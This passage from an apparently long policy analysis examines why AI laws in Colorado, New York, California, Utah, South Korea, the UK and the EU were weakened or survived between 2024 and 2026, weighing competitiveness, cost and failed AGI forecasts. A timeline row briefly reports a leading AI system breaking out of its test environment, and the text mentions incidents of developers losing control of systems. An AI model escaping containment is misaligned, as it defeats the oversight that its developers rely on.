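| Offer a human review of an unfavourable decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

Colorado mostly kept the duties that help people after a bad decision and dropped the ones meant to prevent such decisions. Rodriguez, who also sponsored the replacement, called it "more of a notice bill" in The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026).

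Michelle Daily, an attorney and veterinarian who testified at the bill's first hearing, applied for scientific-writing jobs at 60 and didn't get a single interview. A career coach later told Daily that AI programs were rejecting the applications, partly because they showed too much experience. The 2024 act would have required an employer to check whether its software put older applicants at a disadvantage. SB 189 instead requires the employer to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection within 30 days and, if commercially reasonable, have a person review the decision. Daily said the new law was not ideal but would have made a difference.

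A review would help only the applicants who request one. Suppose a program wrongly rejects 200 applicants and 10 of them request a review. Even if all 10 succeed, the other 190 remain rejected, and the employer can keep using the program unchanged. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing over it.

Under Colorado's replacement law, a human reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and may not simply defer to the system, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The firm also lists broad exemptions, including one for most healthcare organisations covered by US medical privacy law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if the violation can be corrected and the company did not break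 the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Unions and consumer groups welcomed the result as a first step. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he told The Colorado Sun (2026) that it did "nowhere near enough".

### Whether lawsuits, cost or rivalry did it

The lawsuit came too late to explain most of the rewrite. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, about three weeks after the working group had announced its plan, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). SB 189 largely followed the plan, but after the suit began, legislators cut the time companies have to correct a violation from 90 days to 60 and set that right to end in 2030. They probably would not have made the law stricter in this way if they had been acting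 mainly out of fear of the courts.

xAI argued that the 2024 act was too vague. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races or sexes but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The replacement contains neither the duty nor the exemption. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) points out that legislators omitted the diversity provision that the department had challenged. They may have done so because of the suit, but a law without a duty to prevent discrimination has no need for an exception to that duty.

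The judge in the suit suspended enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of Weiser and xAI (Gibson, 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*). The order also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and Weiser's office cannot act on any violation that happens up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. If the state adopted the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI would have until 12 January. If the judge then ruled on 1 March, companies could ignore the law until 15 March without risking a penalty, even though it would have taken effect on 1 January.

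xAI had less success against states that fought back. In March a judge refused to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Minnesota's legislators banned AI tools that undress people in images by 197 votes to 1. xAI waited almost three months to sue, and the judge counted the wait against the company, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) recounts. These laws raised different legal questions, so Colorado might have lost where the others won. But Weiser had little reason to defend an act that the state was about to replace.

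Compliance costs explain more of the weakening of Colorado's law than competition with other states does. Companies warned that the 2024 act seemed to allow unlimited appeals and that handling them would take up most of their staff. School districts also found the law too burdensome, and Polis worried in 2025 about its costs to local governments. School districts and local governments can't move to another state, so these objections had nothing to do with interstate competition.

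Competition with other states gave companies' complaints more weight. Palantir, a large data-analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026, and critics blamed the AI Act. The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* reported that a multibillion-dollar company leaving the state, presumably Palantir, had cited the AI rules. But Palantir did not answer when the Miami Herald (2026) asked why it was moving. The newspaper noted that Denver activists celebrated the departure and that Florida has stronger laws against protest.

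Moving would not have freed Palantir from the act, because the act applied to any company doing business in Colorado. The investment at stake (m in the two-government game) was probably smaller than officials feared. Still, Polis told business leaders after the session that a small to mid-sized state could not set national policy without cutting itself off from opportunity. California has less reason to worry about this because few AI companies could give up its market.

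Polis also signed a law the same day requiring state agencies to review all their regulations at least every five years. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) describes both laws as part of an effort to make the state more attractive to business. Colorado's AI law, like the EU's, was one target of a wider drive against regulation.

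Compliance costs and competition among states therefore explain the rewrite better than the lawsuits do, and the working group's composition explains its form. Both business groups and the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado could accept a notice-based law. Federal hostility probably helped speed up the rewrite, since Trump's executive order came out while the group was still meeting.

In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to delay duties under the new rules until at least twelve months after their final publication (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Weiser leaves office in January 2027, and the promise doesn't bind his successor. Rodriguez, the law's main author, cannot run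 for the Senate again and will leave soon after the law takes effect.

### New York's bargain and California's second attempt

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text almost word for word with California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted most of that text but won back some stricter provisions, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that they would amend it. Her official reason for seeking changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also mentions pressure from the technology industry.

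New York's amendments of 27 March 2026 removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They also reduced the penalties and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the state now identifies large developers by revenue rather than spending on computing. A company that had spent $2 billion on computing but earned only $100 million would have had the full duties under the original text, but is now exempt from the additional duties for large developers.

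Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the changes to New York's law a substantial overhaul, while Morrison Foerster considers the core transparency requirements largely intact. Both are right, because developers still have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but the state no longer has a rule limiting how much risk is acceptable.

New York kept one advantage over California in that its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, has broad power to write rules under the act as well as enforce it. A determined regulator could use that power to make the law stricter without another legislative vote, but the power could go almost unused under a reluctant one.

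California's sharpest cut was the veto of a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and not by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size but mainly requires disclosure. The change in duties therefore seems to have mattered more than his objection to judging models by size.

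SB 53 took effect on time, and California has since moved back towards SB 1047. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that in 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. On 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects these to cover outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a system, such as recent hacking cases. By then, federal officials had been threatening state AI laws for nine months. A legislature with a working disclosure law can add a duty when an incident shows the need for it, without another fight over whether to regulate at all.

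Connecticut's governor signed an AI law on 2 June 2026 despite the same federal threat, less than three weeks after Colorado cut its own. The first duties started on 1 October. Employers must disclose whether AI was a reason when they announce mass layoffs, and they can't defend against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system. Duties on chatbots and on labelling AI-generated content start in 2027. Like Colorado's replacement law, the Connecticut law mostly sets duties to inform people.

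### One sentence to Utah

The White House opposed a Republican bill in Utah in a one-sentence memo dated 12 February. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but names no specific fault. The bill, by Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large AI developers to be open about their safety practices and to protect young users, with fines for violations and protection for whistleblowers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents the memo as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene in individual states.

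Senator Michael McKell, who sponsored the bill in Utah's Senate, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER (2026). If McKell is right, the administration privately made a version of the competitiveness argument that it left out of the memo. The memo also seems inconsistent with Trump's executive order, which exempted child safety from its plan to override state laws.

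Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March to ask for less pressure on Utah and other states. The Republican majority leader still moved to set the bill aside during the House debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

The memo had no legal force, but it could still stop the bill. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so a bill dies if legislative leaders hesitate for a few weeks. Republican leaders also have reasons to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president, unlike Connecticut's Democrats. The timing strongly suggests that the memo hurt the bill, but other House members may have already disliked the bill.

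### South Korea's grace period and Britain's missing bill

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI and the transparency of generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). But the government had already announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, South Korea is also deferring investigations except in exceptional cases.

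The official reason was to help companies take part in the system and meet their obligations, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" and argues that the government used the decree to neutralise the law.

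Park (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue, so deferring the fine changes little. The pause in investigations matters more, because without investigations the government may not learn which companies are ignoring the law.

South Korea's approach still differs from the EU's, which postponed the duties themselves. A Korean company has to comply now and can't count on an exemption for products launched during the grace period. If it doesn't comply, it may also have to explain why to its customers. Officials can start imposing fines when the grace period ends without legislators' approval. They can also extend the grace period on their own, since they promised at least one year and set no maximum.

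The United Kingdom has no comparable law to weaken. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would first seek common international safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

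Although AGI is late, Prime Minister Andy Burnham doesn't think the danger has receded. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute reported evidence that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) gives the transcript.

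Waiting for an international agreement makes sense if the government fears that acting alone would drive companies away, but if every government waits for the others, none will legislate. Waiting also suits ministers who disagree. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, a problem that an international agreement would not solve.

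### The cases side by side

| Law or bill | Type of duty | Who has to comply | Pressure against it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Preventing discrimination, assessing risks, notice | Developers and users of AI for important decisions | Business and public-sector costs, governor, later two legal challenges | Delayed, then replaced by a notice law due on 1 January 2027 |
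| New York RAISE Act (2025) | First a limit on risk, now mainly disclosure | Developers of the most capable models, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Industry and governor | Softened as a condition of signature; due on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure and incident reports | Developers of the most capable models | Industry before adoption, federal threats after it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
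| Connecticut AI law (2026) | Mainly disclosure, in stages | Employers, chatbot companies, model developers | Industry and federal threats | First duties in force since 1 October 2026 |
| Minnesota ban on undressing tools (2026) | Prohibition | Companies offering such tools | xAI's suit | Survived a request for an injunction |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (2024) | Safety and transparency | Companies offering high-impact, high-performance or generative AI | Worries about burdens on companies | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines deferred |
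| California SB 1047 | Safety assessments, audits, shutdown | Developers of the largest models | Industry and governor | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Utah HB 286 | Disclosure and child safety | Large developers | White House memo | No final vote |
| United Kingdom AI bill | Undecided | Probably developers of the most powerful models | Wish for international agreement, divided government | Not introduced |

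### What the surviving laws had in common

Once enacted, AI laws seem more likely to survive if they cover few companies. SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of very rich developers, while Colorado's 2024 act covered employers, lenders, schools and hospitals, many of which could complain to a local legislator. But SB 1047 and the Utah bill also applied to few companies, and neither became law. A few large companies can oppose a bill more effectively than thousands of small ones if they object strongly enough.

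Light duties better explain which laws survived. Every American law in the table that still regulates the most capable models or important decisions about people does so mainly through disclosure. Minnesota's law is an exception because it bans a type of product outright, but almost nobody outside the industry defends tools for undressing people in images without their consent, and companies can obey the ban without giving up much legitimate business. Light duties don't guarantee survival, since Utah's bill failed even though it would have required mainly disclosure.

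Industry support decided the outcome in Colorado, where the 2025 compromise collapsed after technology companies rejected it and the 2026 compromise passed with their backing. Anthropic's support for SB 53 probably made that bill easier to sign. But companies accept bills partly because the duties are light, so it is hard to know how much their support adds to a bill's chances.

The clearest pattern is that laws with longer waits before taking effect were more likely to be weakened. SB 53 took effect about three months after signature and Connecticut's first duties after four, while Minnesota allowed about three. Colorado gave companies more than 20 months and New York more than a year, and both states softened their laws in the meantime. South Korea waited 13 months and then deferred its fines. The EU had set a two-year wait for the duties it later postponed. This fits the research suggesting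 that laws are most vulnerable before anybody has benefited from them. But legislators also allow more time for heavier duties, so the laws with late starts may just be the ones companies would have fought anyway.

The kind of danger a law addresses has affected its survival less than the failed-forecast explanation predicts. Colorado's act, which dealt with discrimination, lost the most after adoption, while California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophes that have not happened, has stayed in force. California is preparing to add to SB 53.

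These nine cases cannot prove that any feature made a law survive. The group is small and drawn mostly from the laws and bills that attracted the most attention. SB 53 had all four features and Colorado's 2024 act had none, so we cannot tell which feature mattered by comparing them. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months, and Connecticut's first duties for only two months.

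A law may also survive because legislators weakened it before adopting it. California and Colorado both ended up with laws that mainly require companies to provide information. California's law counts as a survivor and Colorado's as a rollback largely because Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter bill, while Governor Polis signed Colorado's.

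## What reasons were given, and when

If officials weakened AI laws because they feared foreign rivals, we would expect them to have mentioned those rivals when they acted. If they did so because forecasts had failed, we would expect them to have said that AGI or its dangers had not arrived when predicted, and at least one forecast to have failed before they acted.

The table below covers eleven texts from May 2024 to September 2026. The earliest two are Governor Jared Polis's letter on signing Colorado's AI Act and Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message on California's SB 1047. Senator Ted Cruz's words on the moratorium appeared in the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Executive Order 14365 is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)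 followed three months later. The European texts are the European Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus, its slides for national governments, and the recitals of the final EU regulation. President Donald Trump's and Speaker Mike Johnson's words come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

"Partly" means that the author mentioned a reason only in passing or in general terms. Cost includes harm to innovation.

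| Text | A few of its words | Foreign rivals | Cost | Differing state rules | Unready standards | Failed AGI forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis's signing letter, May 2024 | "patchwork" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Newsom's veto message, September 2024 | "false sense of security" | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cruz on the moratorium, mid-2025 | "a massive gift to communist China" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
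| Commission's proposal, 19 November 2025 | "lack of harmonised standards" | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Commission's slides, 21 November 2025 | "Delay of standards causes legal uncertainty" | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | "a race with adversaries" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White House memo on Utah's bill, February 2026 | "unfixable" | No | No | No | No | No |
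| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | "hinder our national competitiveness" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Recitals of the AI Omnibus, July 2026 | "a significant increase in implementation costs" | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Trump on social media, September 2026 | "hoax" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Johnson's press conference, 15 September 2026 | "we will lose our edge to China" | Yes | No | No | No | No |

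Seven of the eleven texts mention foreign rivals or competitiveness, seven mention cost, and none mentions a failed AGI forecast. These are prominent texts rather than a random sample, so the exact counts mean little, but the lack of any mention of a failed forecast is harder to dismiss.

American officials connected AI rules directly to a contest between countries. Trump wrote in the order that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to strengthen competitiveness, and its slides call simplification "a support tool to EU competitiveness", but it named no rival country. The comparison with foreign companies came from Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which Niestadt says warned that heavy regulation could hold EU companies back compared with those in "other blocs".

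Competitiveness plays an even smaller part in the final regulation. Recital 21 mentions it as a reason to request more standards for manufacturers that have to follow two sets of rules. Recital 40, which justifies the delay, mentions late standards, delays in setting up authorities, and cost. The competitiveness motive is clearer in the documents that led to the regulation than in the final text, which suggests that the EU had an administrative problem.

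Some of the reasons fit neither explanation. In the order, Trump complained that state laws forced companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as the example. Cruz said that without the moratorium, a "DEI speech police" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) would control chatbots' output. This objection does not depend on competition with other countries.

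In his veto message, Newsom came close to rejecting the failed-forecast argument outright, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He objected to the bill's method rather than to acting early.

When EU officials wrote about how AI had changed since 2024, they used the changes to justify more regulation. In recital 10, lawmakers cite technological developments as a reason to ban tools for making sexual deepfakes. In its slides, the Commission lists the development of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, among its reasons for giving the AI Office more systems to supervise. If officials had thought AI was falling short of expectations, these would have been natural places to mention it.

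### Both sides of the moratorium debate wanted to beat China

PBS reported that supporters of the 2025 moratorium argued a patchwork of state laws slowed the industry and made it harder for American companies to compete with China. AP's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted companies to develop technology for the military without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". After the moratorium failed, Cruz told the Senate that China would be pleased.

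Many opponents of the moratorium also wanted to beat China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed it, told AP that everyone in the conservative movement shared this aim but disagreed about how to achieve it. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that Congress, unlike the states, had failed to protect people. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said on the Senate floor, according to IAPP. Her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds that the moratorium could have let large technology companies keep exploiting children and artists.

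The competitiveness argument therefore lost even though hardly anyone in the party disputed the goal of beating China. In the two-government game, a senator who wants to beat China can still vote to keep state laws if they drive away little investment (m is small) or protect children well (b is large), so a speech about China is weak evidence of how a politician will vote.

Neither side said much about when AGI might arrive. The closest thing to a forecast came from Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who defended state laws by writing that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

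### The failed-forecast argument after GPT-5

People with political influence did argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe had failed. OpenAI released its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025, which disappointed many people who had expected a large advance. Two days later David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

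Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become superintelligent. Sacks thought three observations contradicted this:

- The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off.
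- Models were specialising in areas such as coding and mathematics, and no single model was best at everything.

These observations are good evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025. They are much weaker evidence about whether one would happen later, because companies could stay close for years before one of them pulled ahead. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April, put the take-off in 2027. Sacks conceded that the situation could change, but also called AGI "overhyped".

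Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". One disappointing product cannot prove that AGI is not imminent. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a great leap from it. GPT-5 was exactly on the existing exponential trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5 but still took it as evidence against the most extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian.

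California and New York adopted their laws on the most capable models during the months when the failed-forecast argument was most popular. Newsom signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after GPT-5 came out, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Transformer had predicted that policymakers would notice the talk of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for advanced AI, and some probably did. New York softened its law, but the governor's stated complaint was that its duties were too vague.

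### Whether any official act relied on it

Sacks concluded in the August post that five American companies were competing vigorously, which "helps America win the AI race". He did not ask for the repeal of any law, but he still used the argument about failed forecasts to support an argument about rivalry.

AP reports that Sacks publicly supported the moratorium on state laws, which the Senate struck out on 1 July 2025, more than five weeks before GPT-5's release. Disappointment with the model therefore cannot have caused his support, though it may have strengthened it.

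Sacks's reasons later changed again. In November 2025 he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). That warning assumes the race still matters, which fits badly with the idea that AGI is mostly hype.

Sacks had plenty of opportunity to put the failed-forecast argument into official policy. Executive Order 14365 gave the special adviser for AI and crypto a role in choosing which state laws to challenge and in drafting the recommendations to Congress. According to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026), Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, prepared the March framework.

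The framework does not claim that the doomers were wrong. It asks Congress to ensure that security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the most capable models and plan for any national security concerns. That request would make little sense coming from people who thought these models would never be dangerous. The order also describes the country as being in the "earliest days" of a technological revolution, which does not suggest disappointment with the technology.

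There may be an innocent explanation for why these documents do not mention failed forecasts. An executive order has to connect its demands to federal powers, which is easier to do by citing interstate commerce or national security than a missed prediction. The Commission maintained that its changes would not lower the level of protection, so it could hardly argue that protection had become less necessary. Politicians giving speeches do not face these constraints, yet the failed-forecast argument was just as rare in the moratorium debate.

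### The dates side by side

| Date | Forecasts and models | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Elon Musk expects AI smarter than any human, probably within two years | |
| May–June 2024 | | Polis signs Colorado's act with doubts, then promises to revise it |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman suggests superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be "a few thousand days" away | Draghi's report criticises EU rules; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
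| May–July 2025 | | The House passes the moratorium and the Senate strikes it; European companies ask for a two-year pause |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 disappoints; Sacks says the doomers were wrong | Colorado delays its act |
| September 2025 | | Draghi calls for a pause; Newsom signs SB 53 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo expects AGI around 2030 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| December 2025 | | Trump signs the order; New York enacts the RAISE Act |
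| April 2026 | Musk's two years run out | |
| May–July 2026 | A leading AI system breaks out of its test environment | Colorado replaces its act; the EU adopts the AI Omnibus |
| September 2026 | AI companies warn of serious dangers | Johnson and Trump reject new controls |

In all three places, the campaigns to weaken the laws began before GPT-5 was released. Colorado's leaders promised in June 2024 to revise their act, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" that November, and the House passed the moratorium in May 2025. Colorado delayed its act a few weeks after GPT-5's release, but legislators had been trying to change it for months, and the act addresses discrimination, which can occur without AGI.

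Most of the well-known forecasts also still had years left. Altman's forecast of a few thousand days extends to at least 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that very powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, so its absence in 2026 would not refute his forecast.

In November 2025, the month of the Commission's proposal, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and gave a later expected date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Opponents of regulation could fairly cite this as a sign that the most urgent warnings had been too early. But the date had moved by a few years and the original had not yet arrived, and the Commission had already finished collecting evidence for its bill.

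Musk's forecast is the clearest exception. Its two years ended in April 2026, probably without an AI generally smarter than any human. Colorado replaced its act and the EU adopted the AI Omnibus after that, so the forecast's failure could have influenced both, but there is no sign that it did. Neither law concerns a prediction by Musk, and the main plans for both already existed by April.

But a forecast can lose influence before its date passes if people start to doubt it. Suppose a government values an AI law's protection against ordinary harms at 2, and its protection against dangers from AGI at 6 if AGI arrives while the law is in force. If the government puts the chance of that at 50%, it values the law's protection at b = 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. If it lowers the chance to 20% after a disappointing model, b falls to 3.2.

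With c = 2 and m = 2, that is low enough for a government with a rival to cut the law, though a government without rivals would keep it. Doubt about AGI could have contributed to weakening the laws in this way even if no forecast had failed and nobody had mentioned the doubt.

The effect should have been strongest on laws about the most capable models. It could help explain why the White House felt free to attack SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it does little to explain Colorado's rewrite or the EU's delay, which did not apply to the systemic-risk duties.

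### Johnson and Trump in September 2026

AI advanced quickly in 2026, and the warnings became harder to dismiss as speculation. By September, AI companies themselves were warning Congress about the national security risks of their most capable models. If failed forecasts had been the main reason for resisting AI rules, this should have weakened the resistance.

Johnson told reporters on 15 September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

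Johnson's statement is what the rivalry explanation predicts. Faster progress had made AI more valuable, and fear of losing it to China was as strong as before. But Johnson was rejecting a halt to AI development, which would cost far more than any law discussed here. A politician could oppose a halt because of China and still accept audits or incident reports. The statement also shows how easily a politician can respond to a modest proposal by arguing against a much more extreme one.

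Trump's "hoax" claim differs from the failed-forecast argument, though the two may look alike. People who make the failed-forecast argument take the prediction seriously enough to check it against a date, and they should change their position if AI then speeds up. Progress in AI makes no difference to someone who calls the danger a hoax, because they think it was never real. In the game, this person has always given b a low value.

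This kind of disbelief is a separate threat to AI laws, and neither of the two main explanations covers it. Not everyone who wants light rules shares it. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted industry to take the lead on regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

Roll Call's report also includes reasons for inaction that don't depend on a firm view about China or AGI. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the tight timetable before the midterm elections and to other priorities.

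Trump's words were a poor guide to his policy. Two weeks after the "guardrails" post, he signed the voluntary White House Accord with AI companies, and by December six of them had promised to hire outside auditors. If he had believed the danger was entirely invented, he would have had little use for such promises, except perhaps to head off stricter rules.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

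A politician can cite China to make a favour to companies sound patriotic. Senator Maria Cantwell made roughly this accusation when she called the compromise version of the moratorium "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Cantwell was an opponent with no special access to Cruz's motives, so her accusation proves little by itself. But some kinds of evidence can distinguish a real reason from a pretext.

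What officials say in private can help show whether their public reasons are sincere. The Council's secretariat circulated the Commission's slides on the AI Omnibus to a limited group of recipients. The reasons in the slides match those in the public proposal: competitiveness, late standards and cost. This is mild evidence of sincerity, though the Commission was still trying to persuade the governments that received the slides. In Utah, by contrast, the White House gave no specific reason in its memo, and a state senator said that officials had raised national security in private without explaining it. Unexplained reasons are hard to test, so they can easily be used as pretexts.

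Another test of a stated reason is whether officials act on it when that means giving something up. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the sales, according to Transformer. An administration that thinks a state disclosure law could lose the AI race to China should be very reluctant to sell China chips that would help it compete. Supporters of such sales reply that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and the chips were weaker than the best American ones. Transformer also mentions reports that the White House's technology staff had not vetted the deal and that some officials were considering resigning over it. The people who worried most about China may have lost that argument to people who cared more about revenue.

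The moratorium raises a similar doubt. Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House said he fully supported the bill without it. Cruz had said that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be surrendering the AI race, then voted to remove it. Neither could prevent the defeat by then, and Trump returned to the subject with the December order. But their behaviour suggests that they considered the moratorium useful but not vital to national survival.

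A measure is also suspicious if its stated reason doesn't justify all of it. In the March framework, the White House complained of "fifty discordant" state standards, but it also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. Companies would benefit from that protection even if every state had the same rules, so differences between states may have been a real concern, but they were not the only one.

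The Commission's proposal also had aims beyond dealing with late standards. Niestadt reports that the changes would save companies up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from dropping their duty to make sure that staff understand AI. More than half of the maximum saving therefore had nothing to do with missing standards. The Commission openly gave the burden on companies as its reason for dropping the duty, so this was not strictly a pretext.

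Sacks kept the same position on state laws while the public case for it changed from the race with China to the failure of the doomers' predictions and then back to the race. People often have several reasons for one opinion, so this need not be dishonest. But a position that stays the same when the argument for it changes probably doesn't depend on that argument. A general dislike of regulation, or sympathy with the industry, would explain the pattern at least as well as the stated arguments.

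Conversely, officials who privately thought that AGI had failed to arrive could have cited China as a pretext because it sounded more urgent. The best sign of this would be someone who supported an AI safety law before August 2025 and turned against it after GPT-5 disappointed. None of the main figures here did so. Polis had doubts from the start, Cruz and Sacks already wanted to block state laws before GPT-5 came out, and the Commission had begun its simplification programme in February. Newsom moved the other way, vetoing a bill on the most capable models in 2024 and signing one in September 2025.

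## What the rules cost and whether they harm competitiveness

The competitiveness argument holds only if AI safety laws cost companies a lot and that cost makes them lose ground to foreign rivals or invest elsewhere. When officials weakened the laws, they had rough estimates of the cost and very little evidence of lost investment.

### How the Commission estimated its savings

The European Commission expected four changes in its AI Omnibus proposal to save companies up to €429.5 million a year in total (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025).

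| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Duty softened, not dropped |
| Start the high-risk duties later | 34% × €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Adopted, with fixed dates |
| Simplify paperwork for companies just above the small-business limit | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
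| Stop registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Mostly rejected |

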